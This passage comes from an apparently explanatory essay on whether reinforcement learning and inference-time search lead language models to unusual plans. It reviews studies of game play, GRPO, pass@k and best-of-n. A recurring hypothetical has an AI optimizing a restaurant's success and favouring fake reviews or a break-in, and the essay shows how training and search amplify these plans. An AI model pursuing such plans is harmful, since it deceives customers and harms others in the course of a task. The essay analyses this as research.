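To find out whether these trees affected the model's choice of move, Chen and colleagues compared four rules for predicting that choice. All four use a function h that scores how good a position is for the model. It counts patterns such as three in a row with room for a fourth, and adds to the score for pieces near the centre.

The *full-tree* rule scores the positions at the ends of the written lines and works backwards. It assumes that the model picks the best move on its own turns and that the opponent picks the reply that is worst for the model. The *myopic* rule scores the position right after each first move and ignores everything deeper. The *discount* rule combines the two. If the opponent moves next in position s, its value is

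V(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × min V(s′)

where s′ stands for the positions after the replies in the tree. On the model's own turns, "max" replaces "min", and a position at the end of a line just gets its score h. Setting γ to 0 gives the myopic rule, and setting it to 1 gives the full-tree rule. The *no-tree* rule scores every legal move, including those the model never mentioned.

Suppose a model considers two moves. Move A makes three in a row and scores 5, but the opponent's two replies lead to positions worth 4 and 1. Move B blocks the opponent and scores 3, and the two replies lead to positions worth 6 and 2. A third legal move, C, scores 6 but doesn't appear in the reasoning.

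| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Favoured move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-tree | 1 | 2 | not in tree | B |
| Myopic | 5 | 3 | not in tree | A |
| Discount, γ = 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | not in tree | A |
| No-tree | 5 | 3 | 6 | C |

A softmax turns these values into probabilities, so the myopic rule gives A an 88% chance and the full-tree rule gives it 27%. The researchers fitted each rule's parameters to the moves each language model played.

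The myopic rule fitted better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where only one rule predicted the move correctly, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best value of γ was close to zero for every model. In the earlier research on people, the tree-search rule predicted moves better than the myopic rule.

The myopic rule also beat the no-tree rule, so knowing which moves a model wrote down helps predict its choice. It helped most for models that considered only a few moves. When the list is that short, much of the choice is made before the model compares any moves, because the model has already sampled which ones to list.

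I think these results understate how much the models look ahead. The myopic rule itself looks ahead a little, since an opponent's open three in a row is a threat for the next turn. Models that gave such threats more weight won more games. The written trees are also uneven, which could put the full-tree rule at a disadvantage. Suppose two first moves both score 3, and the model considers a reply to only one of them, which lowers that move's score to 1. The full-tree rule then selects the move that the model didn't examine. If models write most about the moves they end up playing, the rule will often be wrong even when looking ahead affected the model's choice.

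Chen and colleagues checked whether their choice of patterns had favoured the myopic rule. With a more general set of 15 features, γ was zero for ten models and between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three. In the example above, γ would have to exceed two thirds for B to overtake A. But changing the features doesn't make the trees more even.

### Deleting parts of the reasoning

Chen and colleagues also deleted paragraphs from three models' reasoning, gave each model its edited text back, and had it choose a move immediately. Deleting only the paragraphs that announced the decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. When they also deleted the whole discussion of the chosen move, the models changed their moves in 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% of turns. The text therefore affects the choice, although the models still picked the same move surprisingly often without that discussion.

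Deleting the longest discussion of a rejected move changed the choice in at most 1.2% of turns. This is weak evidence about whether the models compare moves, because a model that compared A with B and preferred A would still choose A after B was removed.

The researchers then restored part of the discussion of the chosen move. When they restored only the paragraphs that mentioned first moves, the models changed their choice in 2.5 to 4.5% of turns. Restoring the opponent's replies as well lowered these figures by at most 2.1 percentage points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the deeper analysis has a negligible effect.

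But the paragraphs they restored first could include conclusions drawn from deeper analysis. A model might follow a line for four moves and then write, in a separate paragraph, that the first move looks strong. Because that paragraph mentions only a first move, it would be restored without the analysis behind it but would still contain the conclusion. To test the deeper analysis more directly, researchers could edit one distant result, turning a harmless reply into a winning one, and let the model continue reasoning from there. If the model's choice changed, the look-ahead would have affected it.

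The statistical fit and the deletions have different weaknesses, but both point to shallow evaluation, which is probably how these models made most of their choices in this game. Their reasoning contains several candidate moves and some of the consequences, but they seem to compare the candidates mainly by the position right after the first move. Chen and colleagues suggest that this might be sensible. If a model predicts each move correctly 90% of the time, it gets a whole six-move line right only 53% of the time, so distant positions deserve less trust.

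It's unclear how far this applies elsewhere, because the study covers one game and models that reveal their reasoning, most of them from 2025. Shallow judgement may work less well for a proof or a program, where one bad step can ruin the whole thing.

### Shallow search can still find strange plans

The depth of a search is a poor guide to whether the plan it selects is human-typical. A shallow search can select an unusual plan whenever the plan is on the list and the evaluation favours it. In the restaurant example, the success-maximizer only had to compare five numbers to choose the break-in. Myopic choices may therefore not be human-typical, even though Chen and colleagues compare them to the way beginners play an unfamiliar game.

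Breadth may therefore matter more than depth. An empty four-in-a-row board has 36 possible first moves, and a model could write a line about each, including moves a person would never consider. Most real tasks have too many options to list, so the model has to sample candidates. It can then choose an exotic plan only if that plan is likely enough to appear in its reasoning at least once.

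## Does reinforcement learning create new plans or make old ones likelier?

Reinforcement learning changes which plans a model is likely to produce. RLVR, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, might lead it to plans it would never have written before, much as AlphaGo Zero learned strong Go from random play. Or it might turn plans that the base model wrote once in a hundred attempts into the usual ones. In the second case, the model would still be drawing on what it learned from human text, and would mostly have become more reliable.

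### One round of training

Most RLVR now uses a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, often eight. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The training software then computes an *advantage* for each attempt:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

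Finally, it adjusts the network to make the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in the others less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right attempts have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a good step in a failed attempt becomes less likely and a mistake in a correct one more likely. These errors tend to average out over many attempts.

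If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this a zero-advantage group in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. A problem that the model solves 2% of the time produces at least one success in 15% of groups. Training can reward a plan only if the model samples it, so if the only plan that works has a probability of one in a million, it would take about 125,000 groups on that problem before the plan is likely to appear.

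### What the reward could do in theory

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Write m(y) for the starting probability of plan y, π(y) for its new probability and r(y) for its reward. Training then tries to maximize

Σ π(y) × r(y) − β × Σ π(y) × log[π(y) / m(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β is the price of moving. At the best possible π, shifting a little probability from one plan to another can't raise the total. So the gain from adding a little probability to a plan, which is

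r(y) − β × log[π(y) / m(y)] − β

must be the same for every plan. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ m(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

which is the formula for preference optimization from earlier, with a checked result in place of people's preferences.

If β is 0.05, a reward of 1 multiplies a plan's probability by e²⁰, or about 485 million, before rescaling. If only one plan succeeds and it starts at 10⁻¹⁰, it ends up at about 5%. If it starts at 10⁻²⁰, it reaches about 5 × 10⁻¹², which is still negligible. It would have to start at about 2 × 10⁻⁹ to reach 50%.

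The formula multiplies the probability of every fully successful plan by the same factor. If two proofs both pass the check and the conventional one starts out a thousand times as likely as the exotic one, it will still be a thousand times as likely after training. With a small β, the result is close to Bensinger's filter from the restaurant example, which draws plans from the starting distribution and keeps only those that succeed.

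That changes when plans succeed only some of the time, because reinforcement learning then amplifies small differences in reliability. If the restaurant owner's five plans start out as likely as people are to propose them, and each plan's average reward is its chance of success, then training with β at 0.05 raises fake reviews from 2.9% to 58% and the break-in from 0.1% to 40%. Filtering once for success raised the break-in only to 0.2%. So reinforcement learning can, in principle, turn a plan that one person in a thousand would propose into one of a model's two most likely plans.

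In practice, the penalty is often tiny or missing. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, left it out when they compared training methods, and set β to 0.001 when they tested its effect. At that value, the formula multiplies the probability of a plan with a reward of 1 by a number with 435 digits, which would make even a plan that starts at 10⁻²⁰ almost certain. This doesn't happen in real training because the formula assumes every possible plan has been weighed, while a real run uses only the attempts it samples. The obstacle for very rare plans is usually that they are never sampled.

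### How the base model catches up

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over all the problems in a test. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring which problems a model can solve at all.

Success rates with one attempt and with many attempts can rank models differently. For example, a base model might solve each problem on 2% of attempts, while a trained model solves half the problems on 90% of attempts and never solves the others. With one attempt per problem, the base model would solve 2% of the problems on average and the trained model 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model would solve 99% and the trained model 50%. The base model would overtake the trained model at 35 attempts.

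Yue and colleagues found such crossings in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. They sampled models from before and after RLVR up to 1,024 times per problem. The starting models were base models in mathematics, but those for programming and picture problems had already had some further training. The RLVR-trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the starting models caught up and usually passed them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at k = 128.

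They also followed a single training run, in which Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 2,000 competition problems and tested on 821 similar ones.

| Training steps | Practice problems, pass@1 | Practice problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
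| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on the practice problems more than quadrupled, while the share the model could solve in 256 tries slowly fell. After step 150, most of the improvement was on problems the model had practised.

With enough tries, a base model that is guessing will sometimes reach the right number through a wrong argument. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the hardest grade-school math problems that each model could solve. The base model had at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where solutions have to pass a set of tests, which is almost impossible to do by luck.

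The trained models also solved few problems that the starting models couldn't. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

To see whether the solutions were new, the researchers measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model predicts a text well. For the base model, the trained model's solutions had about as low a perplexity as its own most typical solutions. The researchers tested only two problems, with 16 solutions per problem from each model. The result suggests that training had mostly concentrated the model's output on solutions the base model was already likely to produce.

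Reduced variety explains only some of the lost range. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's helped a little, but the trained model still fell behind at large k. Adding a KL penalty of 0.001 left accuracy on single attempts about the same but lowered pass@128, which is odd because the penalty is meant to keep a model close to its starting point.

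On new problems, training caused a small loss of 5 points at k = 256 and a gain of 18 points at k = 1, so the trained model is the better choice for anyone who wants a single good plan. A problem with no success in 256 tries could still have a success rate of up to about 1%, so calling it "unsolvable" is too strong.

Pass@k also doesn't measure how closely a solution resembles one a person would have written. Two models can reach the same answer, one by a textbook method and the other by a trick that nobody teaches, and both receive full credit. Yue and colleagues show that a few hundred steps of RLVR led these models to few solutions outside their earlier range.

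### Longer training

A few hundred training steps may be too few for reinforcement learning to create new plans. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this objection to ProRL (2025), which introduced a method for much longer training. The method periodically resets the reference model, from which the KL penalty measures the trained model's distance. ProRL reported that its trained models solved some tasks that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given.

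The formula shows why resets could matter. With β at 0.05, the only successful plan rises from a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to 5 × 10⁻¹² in the first round. If each later round starts from the previous round's result, the plan reaches 0.2% in the second round and becomes almost certain in the third. This is again the theoretical ideal, because in practice the model would still have to sample the plan at some point.

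Yao and colleagues think both sides are right about different stages of training. They work out how much one training step changes a token's score z, on average, before the softmax:

Δz(v) = η × π(v) × [(1 − π(v)) × A(v) − Σ π(u) × A(u)]

Here η is the learning rate, A(v) is the advantage of choosing token v, and the sum covers all the other tokens. Because π(v) multiplies the whole expression, the update barely changes a token that the model rarely chooses, even if its advantage is large.

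Suppose a model has a common move that works fairly well, a common move that fails, and a rare move that works best. At first, the model mostly samples the two common moves, so training shifts probability from the bad move to the decent one, and the rare one stays rare. Once the bad move has nearly disappeared, the decent move's reward is about average. If the model then samples the rare move, that move has a positive advantage and starts to replace the decent one. The model would therefore use a narrower range of moves than before if training stopped early, though further training could widen that range.

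Reinforcement learning favors a rare plan over a common one only if the rare plan gets more reward on average. RLVR usually gives every correct answer the same reward, so a rare plan can have an advantage only if the usual plan sometimes fails. If a familiar method always works, every attempt gets a reward of 1, every advantage is zero, and the reward doesn't push the model toward stranger plans. We should therefore expect reinforcement learning to produce unusual plans mainly on problems where the usual ones are unreliable.

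The team also tried a version of GRPO that makes failed attempts less likely but doesn't directly reward successful ones. Lowering the probability of a token in a failed attempt raises all the others in proportion to their existing probabilities, which preserves more variety. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on 7,500 problems and tested it on the 2025 AIME. With 256 attempts, the base model and the ordinary GRPO model both solved 46.7% of the problems, and the new version solved 66.7%. With one attempt, the base model scored 6.4%, ordinary GRPO 9.2% and the new version 9.5%.

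The contest has only 30 problems, so the difference at 256 attempts amounts to six problems. On the 2024 contest, all the trained versions, including ordinary GRPO, ended slightly ahead of the base model. The experiment is fair evidence that the loss of range depends on the training method. It is much weaker evidence for the second stage, because the variety of ordinary GRPO's outputs collapsed during training and the experiment did not show it recovering.

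### Help from a teacher

Cai and colleagues dealt with zero-advantage groups directly, by giving the model solutions. They sampled each model 256 times per problem to find out which problems it could solve easily, rarely or not at all. They then picked 20 problems near the limit of its ability, ten just inside and ten just outside, and had a teacher write detailed solutions. They trained the model briefly on these solutions, then used ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times, measuring the model's new limit each time.

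Across five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models had left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, counting a problem once for each model that failed it, and 226 of these became solvable. The totals also imply that 38 problems the base models had solved were no longer solved.

Plain RLVR has a small effect on average, but the effect varies widely between models. On the 2024 AIME, it reduced the pass@256 of a Llama model from 53.3% to 36.7%. On the 2025 contest, it raised that of Qwen3-8B from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did. So plain RLVR doesn't always narrow a model's range, even in runs of a few hundred steps.

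In the curriculum, however, the new ideas come from the teacher, and reinforcement learning makes them reliable. Yue and colleagues saw something similar with *distillation*, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning. Their distilled model clearly outperformed its base model at every k. How human-typical a student's plans are depends on its teacher, as with the chess network that learned from Stockfish. A student can therefore learn exotic plans by imitation if its teacher found them through reinforcement learning.

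### Twenty steps at 10% each

A model that practises the steps of a plan separately can also become able to carry out the whole plan without help, even if it has never sampled that plan. Byrnes used this point to question ProRL's claim to have found new solution paths. Suppose a problem takes twenty correct steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of getting the whole plan right is 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, that chance becomes 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

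Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, built an experiment around the same arithmetic. They invented four systems of symbols with rules for combining two items, so that the models couldn't have memorized the answers. In one system, letters stand for digits in base 7, and each item is a move forward or backward along a line. Moving forward "ad" (3 steps) and then back "ef" (33 steps) is the same as moving back "ec" (30 steps).

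The models practised only on single combinations, with 3,200 examples from each system, but the test problems required chaining two to five. The original models had failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After 100 steps of GRPO, 22.6% of those failed problems reached a success rate of at least 12.5%, averaging about 60%. The product of a model's success rates on the separate steps predicted its success on the whole chain well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

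This is an important exception to the rule that a plan must be sampled to become likelier. Training never rewarded a five-step solution. But the network uses the same connections for many problems, so training on one step makes every plan containing that step likelier, including plans the model has never written.

Wang and colleagues describe the result as a new capability, arguing that a model that fails despite exhaustive sampling lacks the capability. But 128 attempts aren't exhaustive. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time will get all five right 0.24% of the time, and it has a 27% chance of doing so at least once in 128 attempts. Some of the problems that looked impossible were probably just difficult. The Llama and Gemma models also became worse at some single steps they had previously done well.

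### Is that a new plan?

Byrnes argues that raising a model's chance of producing each step from 10% to 95% can't reasonably be called creating a new solution path, because the model could already do every part of it. That describes the individual steps fairly, but the whole plan is new for anyone who has to predict what the model will do. At 10% per step, a model that had made one attempt per second since the Big Bang would have had less than a 1% chance of producing the whole plan.

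Whether the plan is also exotic depends on how people would do the task, which the base model's success rate doesn't reliably show. The twenty steps could be a long calculation that any accountant would do in the same order. In that case, training has taught the model to carry out a human-typical plan that the base model carried out unreliably. The invented symbol systems seem to be an example, since a patient person who knew the rules would work through them in much the same way.

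The twenty steps could also be choices. A proof might branch twenty times, and at each branch a mathematician would take the right turn one time in ten. If the model starts out with human habits, its initial probability of writing the whole proof, 10⁻²⁰, is roughly the human probability too. After training, the model writes this proof a third of the time, while people would still almost never find it.

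For that to happen, the unusual steps have to be rewarded somewhere. They could be, if each reflects a habit that helps on many problems but that people find tedious, such as working through every small case before guessing at a pattern. The model would pick up the habit on easy problems, where it succeeds often enough to be rewarded, and then apply it twenty times in a row on a hard one. None of these studies compared the models' solutions with what people would have written, so they don't show how often training makes clumsy plans reliable rather than making strange ones common.

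### Learning when to use a familiar move

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, examined models' internal activity to find out what training had added. They used this activity to sort the sentences in each trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they found a steering vector that made the base model perform that kind of step.

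They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the solution while the trained model processed the same text. Wherever the trained model would have chosen a different token, the software looked up which category was active in the trained model and added the matching vector to the base model's hidden state. If training had taught the model new kinds of reasoning, the base model shouldn't have been able to produce them just because these vectors were added.

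The hybrid closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the trained one for four models trained purely with reinforcement learning, but only about 11% for four models that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning. In the 32-billion-parameter pair, the base model scored 69.5% on grade-school problems, the hybrid 95.5% and the trained model 97.2%. Two of the hybrids closed only 20 to 28% of the gap when the categories were chosen at random, and they did worse than the base models when the vectors were random.

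*Thinking Sparks!*, by Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), offers similar evidence. They tracked which attention heads became active on competition problems as small models trained. Fine-tuning on written solutions added many new heads, and most stayed active until the end. GRPO switched a few on and off as the reward rose and fell, leaving a small set active at the end. The evidence that these heads matter is less consistent. Disabling the new heads lowered one distilled model's score on a 30-problem contest by about one problem, but raised a larger model's score by about four.

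The hybrid result fits Byrnes's view that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to continue, when to backtrack and when to try something else, but it offers only limited support. The hybrid gets a lot of help from the trained model, which decides where to intervene and which move to suggest. The test problems were also fairly easy. Yue and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 96% of a similar set within 256 attempts, so little in that set required a new kind of reasoning.

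Planning is mostly choosing when to do what. A chess player who knows how all the pieces move still has to learn which move to make. If a model learns to put familiar moves in an order that nobody would have chosen, the plan didn't come from people even though its moves did. So the finding shows where the parts of a plan come from, but not how typical the assembled plan is.

### How much does imitation still contribute?

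In July 2026, Byrnes defended the view that language models still get most of their capability from imitation. Byrnes counts both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning as imitation, and doesn't dispute that RLVR is very useful.

Part of the case is that RLVR supplies much less information than pretraining. In pretraining, the model can learn something from every token. In RLVR, it may write thousands of tokens and receive only a signal of whether the answer was right, which carries at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the average is about 0.08 bits per attempt. Byrnes estimates that even if developers used half of all training compute on RLVR, it might supply only about 0.01% of the information.

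Byrnes also points out that models' written reasoning is still readable. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so the reasoning doesn't have to stay in ordinary language. If reinforcement learning had shaped most of what the model does, Byrnes would expect the reasoning to drift towards something like random tokens from several languages. It can look odd, but it is much closer to English than to such a mixture.

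Byrnes also compares the two stages by how far each narrows the possibilities. Suppose random text would solve a task with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, imitation raises this to 0.1%, and RLVR raises it to 90%. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit of selection, imitation contributes 322 bits and RLVR about 10. These numbers are invented, but the proportions would be similar for most tasks that a base model can occasionally do. The result is also much the same for the twenty-step plan if it takes a long text to write out, because random tokens would then produce it with a probability far below even 10⁻²⁰.

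The best reply to the argument from information is that some bits affect behavior more than others. One commenter said that knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for takes up space in the network but doesn't explain how the model behaves. Its goals and ways of reasoning could take up little space and still affect everything it does. Byrnes largely agreed, but added that pretraining shapes goals too. A model that continues "I'm cold" with "so I'll put my coat on" has learned something like a goal from text.

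Another commenter wondered why companies would devote a large share of their compute to something so inefficient. The likely reason is that pretraining has diminishing returns and mostly teaches things customers never ask for, while RLVR improves exactly what they pay for. Information content is therefore a poor measure of practical importance.

Readable reasoning is also weaker evidence than it looks, because mathematicians and Go players can explain new ideas in ordinary words, and a model's text can be clear while omitting or misreporting what the network did. Byrnes replied that the claim was only that RLVR can't have *totally* transformed models whose reasoning we can still follow. By comparison, a teenager who becomes a research mathematician will write notes that her younger self couldn't have understood at all. AlphaZero surpassed what people had learned about chess and Go over centuries,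 in training runs of up to 72 hours, and Byrnes sees nothing on that scale in language models.

That seems right, but the count of bits has a different implication for plans. In the restaurant example, a person would propose the break-in one time in a thousand, and ten bits of selection are enough to make it the model's standard answer. The 322 bits from imitation explain why the model can write a coherent plan about restaurants and websites at all, and the last ten can determine which coherent plan it writes. Imitation could therefore supply nearly all of a model's capability while reinforcement learning determined whether its plans were human-typical. Byrnes also expects more RLVR to dilute the human-like behavior that models learn from text.

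The two sources are also getting harder to separate. A company can train one model with reinforcement learning, then train the next to imitate the first model's successful attempts. Byrnes counts this as reinforcement learning if another company's RLVR produced the original reasoning, even though the second model learns by copying. On that definition, some of what looks like imitation in a newer model comes from an earlier model's trial and error.

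### From small open models to frontier ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Researchers use them because they can download both the base and trained versions, and because sampling hundreds of answers to every problem is practical. Byrnes repeatedly warns that such results are old and don't reflect the best current methods. A commenter guessed that the hybrid study's account was true of early RLVR models but explains less each year.

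A model's size can affect what reinforcement learning teaches it. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), earlier work found that models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters couldn't learn to use a search tool from reinforcement learning alone because training was too unstable. They first had to imitate a larger model. Someone who tested only models this small might conclude that reinforcement learning can't teach the skill.

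On a standard set of competition-style problems, the hybrids in the hybrid study closed 95% and 83% of the gap for the two smallest models trained with reinforcement learning, but only 50% and 60% for the two largest. The share did not decline with model size on grade-school problems. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the steering may work less well on long solutions. But the result doesn't support the idea that reinforcement learning adds even less to what larger base models can already do.

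Larger models differ in ways that could make training either less or more likely to create new plans. A better base model can already make more kinds of moves and occasionally solve more problems, which leaves fewer for training to add. But it also fails completely on fewer practice problems, so it earns rewards on harder ones and can combine what it learns there into longer plans. Developers of frontier models can also train for longer and on far more kinds of tasks. The experiments above mostly scored single finished answers, and Yue and colleagues suggest that a model that acts, receives the result and acts again might have experiences that its base model would never have generated.

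One of Byrnes's readers asked whether anyone had sampled a 2026 frontier base model a thousand times per problem on current programming or mathematics tests. That would be the obvious way to update the pass@k dispute, but companies rarely release the base models needed. To find out whether training had made the plans less human-typical, researchers would also have to give people the same problems and compare their approaches with the models'.

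## How far does search at inference time reach beyond the model's usual plans?

Unlike reinforcement learning, which raises the odds of a plan by changing the network, inference-time search leaves the network unchanged and runs it more. In the simplest method, *best-of-n*, a program samples n complete plans, a verifier scores each one, and the program returns the highest-scoring plan. By the formula from the errands example, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, a plan with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing among 1,000 samples.

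### At most n times as likely

Best-of-n can return only a plan that the model has drawn, and the chance of drawing a plan at least once in n attempts is never more than n × p. So selection makes any plan at most n times as likely as before, however highly the verifier scores it. With 1,000 draws, the twenty-step plan from the previous section, which the base model writes with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, reaches 10⁻¹⁷ at best. (Quantilizers, a proposed kind of cautious planner, rely on a similar cap.)

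Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, derived the exact probability that best-of-n returns plan y, assuming no two plans have the same score:

π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

F(y) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The formula subtracts the chance that every draw scores lower than y from the chance that no draw scores higher. For the restaurant owner's original goal, suppose the draws follow human habit and the verifier scores each plan by its true chance of success.

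| Plans drawn | Either harmless plan | Free desserts | Fake reviews | Break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 12% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 20% | 54% | 25% | 1% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 5% | 86% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 37% | 63% |

A hundred draws mostly select fake reviews. The break-in, the only exotic plan on the list, becomes the likeliest result at about 700 draws.

Researchers often summarise the total shift with the KL divergence. For best-of-n, Beirami and colleagues proved that this is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, which many papers had given as the exact value. For 1,000 draws the limit is 5.9, and the true figure in the restaurant example is 5.0. The gap can be much wider. If a model has only two equally likely answers, best-of-n soon returns the better one almost every time, and further draws change little. The divergence then never exceeds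 0.69, while the limit given by the formula keeps growing with n.

The best of n sampled plans beats a single new sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, so the best of nine can already win 90% of such comparisons. Someone who wants a better plan than usual therefore gets most of the benefit from the first few samples, and only someone looking for a very rare plan has a reason to sample thousands.

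*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proved that, under simplifying assumptions, best-of-n and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty approach the same distribution as outputs get longer. This requires n to grow exponentially with length, so if 1,000 draws are enough for a plan of a certain length, a plan twice as long needs a million.

### Checking one step at a time

Search needs far fewer samples if a program can check unfinished plans. In the earlier example, the model has a 10% chance of getting each of twenty steps right. If a reliable checker approves or rejects each step as the model writes it, the model needs about ten draws per step, or 200 in total. If the checker can judge only finished plans, the model needs to draw about 10²⁰ complete plans. The cap on selection still applies to each step, but the gains multiply across steps, so a tenfold gain at each of twenty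 steps is a gain of 10²⁰ overall.

The search can tolerate some mistakes by the checker. If the checker wrongly approves 1% of bad steps, all twenty approved steps are right 18% of the time, so a program that also checks the finished plan needs five or six tries on average. If it approves 10% of bad steps, the program needs about 380,000 tries. Those tries take about 40 million draws in total, which is still far fewer than 10²⁰.

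Building such a checker is often the hard part, because it has to identify which unfinished plans can still succeed. A proof checker can confirm that a line follows from the ones before it, but not that the line helps complete the proof. A checker can also be biased against unusual plans. In the errands example, the best route might begin at the farthest shop, and a checker that rejected any first stop that looked like a detour would rule out that route.

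*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the language model itself as the checker. One test was the game of making 24 from four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13. GPT-4 proposed several first equations, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. It then rated each set of remaining numbers three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". An outside program kept the five best sets and prompted GPT-4 for the next equation. This process produced an answer after three rounds.

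On 100 fairly hard puzzles, GPT-4 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning succeeded 4% of the time. The tree search solved 45% when it kept one candidate per round and 74% when it kept five. Ordinary reasoning solved only 49% even when the model got 100 attempts at each puzzle and needed just one to be right. This seems to be because about 60% of ordinary answers had already failed after the first equation, and the model then kept working with numbers that could no longer make 24.

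The answers were still ordinary, such as (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Tree search made the model far more reliable at a puzzle people can do, but GPT-4 both proposed the steps and judged them, so an approach it didn't propose or rated poorly had little chance. The same applies to tasks without a right answer, such as creative writing. Yao and colleagues had the model draft several plans for a writing task and vote for the best, which would tend to favour the kinds of plans it already rates highly.

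### Searching over ideas

Sampling more answers helps little if they all use the same idea. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* that repeated samples for a programming problem often differed only in small details of the code. They had GPT-4o-mini write five ideas for each of 75 problems and then 25 programs for each idea. The success rate for a given idea tended towards either 0% or 100%, so writing another program from a bad idea rarely helps.

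Their method, PlanSearch, varies the ideas before the model writes any code:

1. The model lists three to six observations about the problem.
2. A program forms every combination of at most two observations, including the empty one. Four observations give 11 combinations.
3. For each combination, the model derives new observations, and the program combines those in the same way.
4. The model turns each resulting combination into a solution in plain English. It is then told to suppose that this solution is wrong, and writes a criticism and a second solution.
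5. The model translates every solution into pseudocode and then into Python.

PlanSearch usually produces 300 to 400 programs. On contest problems from mid-2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 40.3% with one attempt, 55.6% with 200 ordinary attempts, and 77.0% with 200 attempts from PlanSearch. Wang and colleagues also had a model judge whether pairs of programs used the same idea. Methods with a larger share of pairs using different ideas gained more from extra attempts.

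The second step forces the model to pair observations it might otherwise not connect. But PlanSearch can only pair observations the model has generated, so it explores combinations of a few familiar ones and would miss a solution that depends on an observation the model never generates.

Variety also lowers the quality of a typical attempt. PlanSearch often reduced accuracy on the first attempt, including for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because many of the extra ideas are wrong. PlanSearch needs a verifier to be useful. Each contest problem comes with a few public tests. When Wang and colleagues discarded programs that failed these tests, 20 submissions did as well as 200 unfiltered ones.

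### Search around the model and in its text

Researchers can use board games to compare search run by an outside program with search that a model writes out. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer on text describing game positions and the values that strong game programs assigned to moves. The model could list the legal moves, estimate the chance of winning after each, and describe the resulting position.

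The *external* search placed this network inside a tree search like AlphaGo's. In chess, the estimated rating was 2,923 without search, 2,988 with 100 simulations per move and 3,209 with 2,000. From 250 simulations upwards, each doubling added between 26 and 52 points. The search mostly tried moves the network rated highly, but it also spread a small share of the probability evenly over all legal moves, so a move the network rated poorly could still get a simulation.

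For the *internal* search, Schultz and colleagues trained the network further on written search trees so that it could write a whole tree in one response. The network lists its best few moves, follows each for a step or two, and carries the results back to the start. In one position, it at first preferred a move to d6. After following its top three moves one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. Deeper analysis seemed to cause such reversals only rarely in the four-in-a-row traces. This is a single example, but the network's rating also rose as it wrote larger trees. Written look-ahead can therefore change a model's choices when the model has learned from trees in which look-ahead matters.

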